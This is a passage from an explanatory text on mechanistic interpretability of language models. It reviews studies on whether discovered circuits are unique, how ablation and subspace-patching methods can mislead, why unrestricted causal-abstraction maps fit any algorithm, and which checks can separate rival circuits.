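Few researchers search for other circuits that fit as well, but anyone can repeat an analysis on new prompts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target word.

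They drew the words from four bands, based on how often the words appeared in the models' training text, plus a mixed condition, and took three independent samples of prompts for each. The search method tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. It produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from two samples of the same word-frequency band overlapped by only 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Between 21% and 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Someone who ran the analysis once per band could easily have reported separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

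The circuits could be used interchangeably. A circuit's accuracy on prompts from another sample of the same band was 99.0 to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample. To compare bands, the researchers started with the connections shared by all five conditions (the common core) and added those found only in one band's circuits. These additions helped 81 to 97% as much on the other bands as on their own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits. The common core was rich in two kinds of attention head that earlier work had linked to copying: heads that attend to the previous word, and heads that find a repeated pattern and copy what followed it.

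Small differences between samples probably change which connections the search keeps because several connections can replace one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the models contain several independent routes or one route with replaceable parts. Finding out would require removing several of the circuits at once.

They also found that a common shortcut makes incomplete circuits look faithful. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. For the common core, this raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the accuracy in the largest model came from connections outside the circuit.

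The same group repeated the main comparisons on a grammar task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Circuits again differed between samples, and the band-specific connections transferred 94 to 99% as well to other bands.

### Whole components or single neurons

How stable a circuit looks also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. They built each circuit twice, once from attention heads and whole MLP layers and once from single MLP neurons.

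When circuits were built from whole components, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Most of the selected components were needed for every task. In the two Gemma 2 models, more than 93% of them were MLP layers, so a circuit for addition consisted mostly of layers that any task would use.

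Neurons showed the reverse pattern. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's, but the shared circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for one prompt. In the model with the fewest neurons, selecting 10% gives about 23,000 per prompt, of which about 900 would belong to the shared circuit. Many of the rest probably had small effects and were selected only because the number to select was fixed. This can't explain the whole difference between neurons and components, since neurons were much less consistent at every selection size from 1% to 30%.

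The circuits depended more on the ranking method than on the task. When Li and Subramani used a second method to estimate the effects, its component circuits overlapped by 23% with the first method's circuits for the same task. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Preliminary results suggested that circuits built from latents, a possible compromise between layers and neurons, also aren't both consistent and specific.

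### How many of the neurons are necessary

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata asks Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Removing 18 specific neurons makes the model answer Simba, while removing 18 random neurons has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change. He used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every one.

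Yavuz used questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values on the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, Simba) in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

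The full set of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. This was more common when the model's confidence was low, as measured by the margin (the score of the right answer minus the score of the intermediate one). It happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory.

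Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose intervening on any one of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, and these effects add up. With a margin of 2, intervening on any five neurons changes the answer, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. With a margin of 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The neurons are equally interchangeable in both cases. Finding no alternative in a confident model is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is unique, especially when the search covers only 12 neurons.

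In a second experiment, on questions about capital cities, two kinds of ablation gave conflicting results. Setting 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. This result held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. Those activations barely changed from one question to the next, typically differing by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5.

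Zeroing the neurons showed that the model depends on their usual level of activity whatever the prompt, but resampling showed that they contribute little to distinguishing Paris from Stockholm. Someone who used only zero ablation, even with a random control, might have mistakenly reported a circuit for capital cities.

The *Lion King* neurons did better on this check, but not perfectly. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85 to 92% of its original size, compared with 152 to 189% for activations from the matching question. Part of the effect therefore came from general disruption, which didn't depend on information about Simba.

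### Patching a dormant direction

Replacing only part of an activation vector can create an effect that the network's normal computation doesn't have. The method is called subspace patching. A researcher runs the model on prompts A and B, then changes B's activation along one direction v so that it matches A's along that direction:

new h_B = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v.

The model may then answer as it did on prompt A even if v is not the feature direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed why this can happen.

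Take a component with two dimensions. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second could change the output, but it is the same for both prompts, so it is normally dormant. Let h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the new activation is

(−1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, a value that neither prompt produces on its own, and this changes the output. The patch turns a difference along a direction that the network doesn't read into a change along one that it does.

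In this case, patching the whole component reveals the mistake. B's activation becomes (1, 0), but the second coordinate stays at 0, so the output doesn't change. Splitting v into its two parts and patching along each separately also changes nothing, because one part doesn't affect the output and the other is the same for both prompts.

MLP layers have plenty of room for this. GPT-2 small has 3,072 units in each MLP layer but a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the units' activity never reach the stream. For the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found another direction for name order, which passed further checks on how the model computes and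 uses that information. They consider patching in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

The same numbers also fit a description in which the component holds two copies of the feature, one along (1, 1)/√2 and one along (1, −1)/√2. Their effects on the output always cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but think it implausible as a general explanation, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

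### Maps that can match any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable of the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's coordinates from the second run into the first, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of swaps that match is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

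Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These are roughly that different inputs give different activations and that the rest of the network can produce every output.

XOR illustrates the idea behind the result. Suppose a layer turns the four inputs into four different vectors, arranged in no useful way. A flexible enough map can learn which vector belongs to which input, work out "at least one is true" for each, and store the answer in a separate coordinate. When the researcher swaps the value of that coordinate, the map can convert the result back into an activation that makes the later layers give the required output, so the swap succeeds because the map has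 done the computation.

In experiments on the sentences about names, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this trivial result but assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds for these variables. A linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They found that simpler maps could reach perfect accuracy as training progressed, which suggests comparing the simplest map that works for the trained network with the simplest that works for an untrained copy. Linear maps still don't protect against dormant directions, since the patches in Makelov and colleagues' examples were all linear.

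### Does a circuit have to be unique?

Defenders of circuit analysis have three replies to these results. One is that circuits with different connections may carry out the same mechanism. The Pythia results support this for copying, and Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it further by copying the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one frequency band to a prompt in another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But the exchange worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the stream may contain little besides the answer, so two different routes to an answer could both pass this test. The transfer of connections between bands is better evidence for a shared route. The reply also doesn't apply to every pair of rival circuits, because {p, q} and {r,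 s} follow different algorithms.

Another reply is that redundancy may be a real property of the network. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the main heads for the Mary and John task are removed. McGrath and colleagues later observed similar compensation elsewhere and called it the hydra effect. A method that finds only one route through such a network gives an incomplete account of it. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that their circuits are all active in normal operation. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it runs each circuit with every other connection set to zero, and the circuit may behave differently alongside the rest of the network.

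The third, pragmatic reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and let us control it, so it doesn't matter if other explanations do this equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question and that explanations should be falsifiable. Two rival circuits can both meet these standards, and whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Intervening on either path A or path B can make a model use simpler words, but anyone who wants to guarantee that it never does so has to know about both.

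### Checks that can separate rivals

Rival circuits give the same results on the tests used to select them, so an investigator needs a test for which their predictions differ. In the XOR network, {p, q} and {r, s} both give the correct output for every ordinary input, but their predictions differ when someone switches off two units at once.

| Units switched off | Errors if {p, q} is the mechanism | Errors if {r, s} is the mechanism | Actual errors |
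|---|---|---|---|
| p and s | Only the first input true | Both true | Both true |
| q and r | Only the second input true | Either one true alone | Only the second input true |

Each account makes one correct prediction and one wrong one, as we'd expect if the network runs both computations and adds their results. Further tests on ordinary inputs could not have shown this. As with neuron labels, the predictions have to be made before the test.

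Resampling the prompts is an easier check. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend drawing at least three independent samples, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. They also recommend testing each circuit on the other samples' prompts before concluding that circuits with different structures use different mechanisms. Searching for a rival circuit with a penalty on overlap, as Chen and colleagues did, is a stricter test, because ordinary repeats may keep finding the same solution.

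Researchers can also try a test on networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr, a 2023 tool, converts a written program into transformer weights, so they know exactly which parts carry out each step. Chen and colleagues object that scoring a method by how well it matches the built-in circuit assumes there is only one right answer. This is a flaw in the scoring more than in the networks, since whoever built the network can also work out which other circuits would be valid. Compiled networks also tend to be much tidier than trained ones, which is a more serious limitation.

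Bayat Makou and colleagues instead trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the final token. Under the other, it had to ignore the earlier tokens and answer from a memorised table. In six of the networks, removing the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged only the copying, and removing the MLPs in those layers damaged only the memorised answers.

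The researchers then applied their usual analysis to these six. Circuits from different samples of the same rule overlapped by 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Random circuits of the same sizes overlapped by about 14%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the transfer test can detect separate mechanisms, which makes the lack of separation in the Pythia models more convincing. But the two rules were about as different as they could be, and the researchers knew which groups of components each rule needed but not the exact connections.

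Another option is to train a network that has fewer possible circuits. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the networks to find the parts responsible for several simple tasks. The resulting circuits were small, and many of their neurons matched recognisable concepts. A network with fewer connections has fewer alternative ways to perform the same task, although sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that only one circuit works.

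Sparse weights made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A circuit in a sparse network is evidence only about that network, because a dense model trained on the same text may do the same task differently. The researchers had only preliminary results on using sparse networks to explain existing dense ones.
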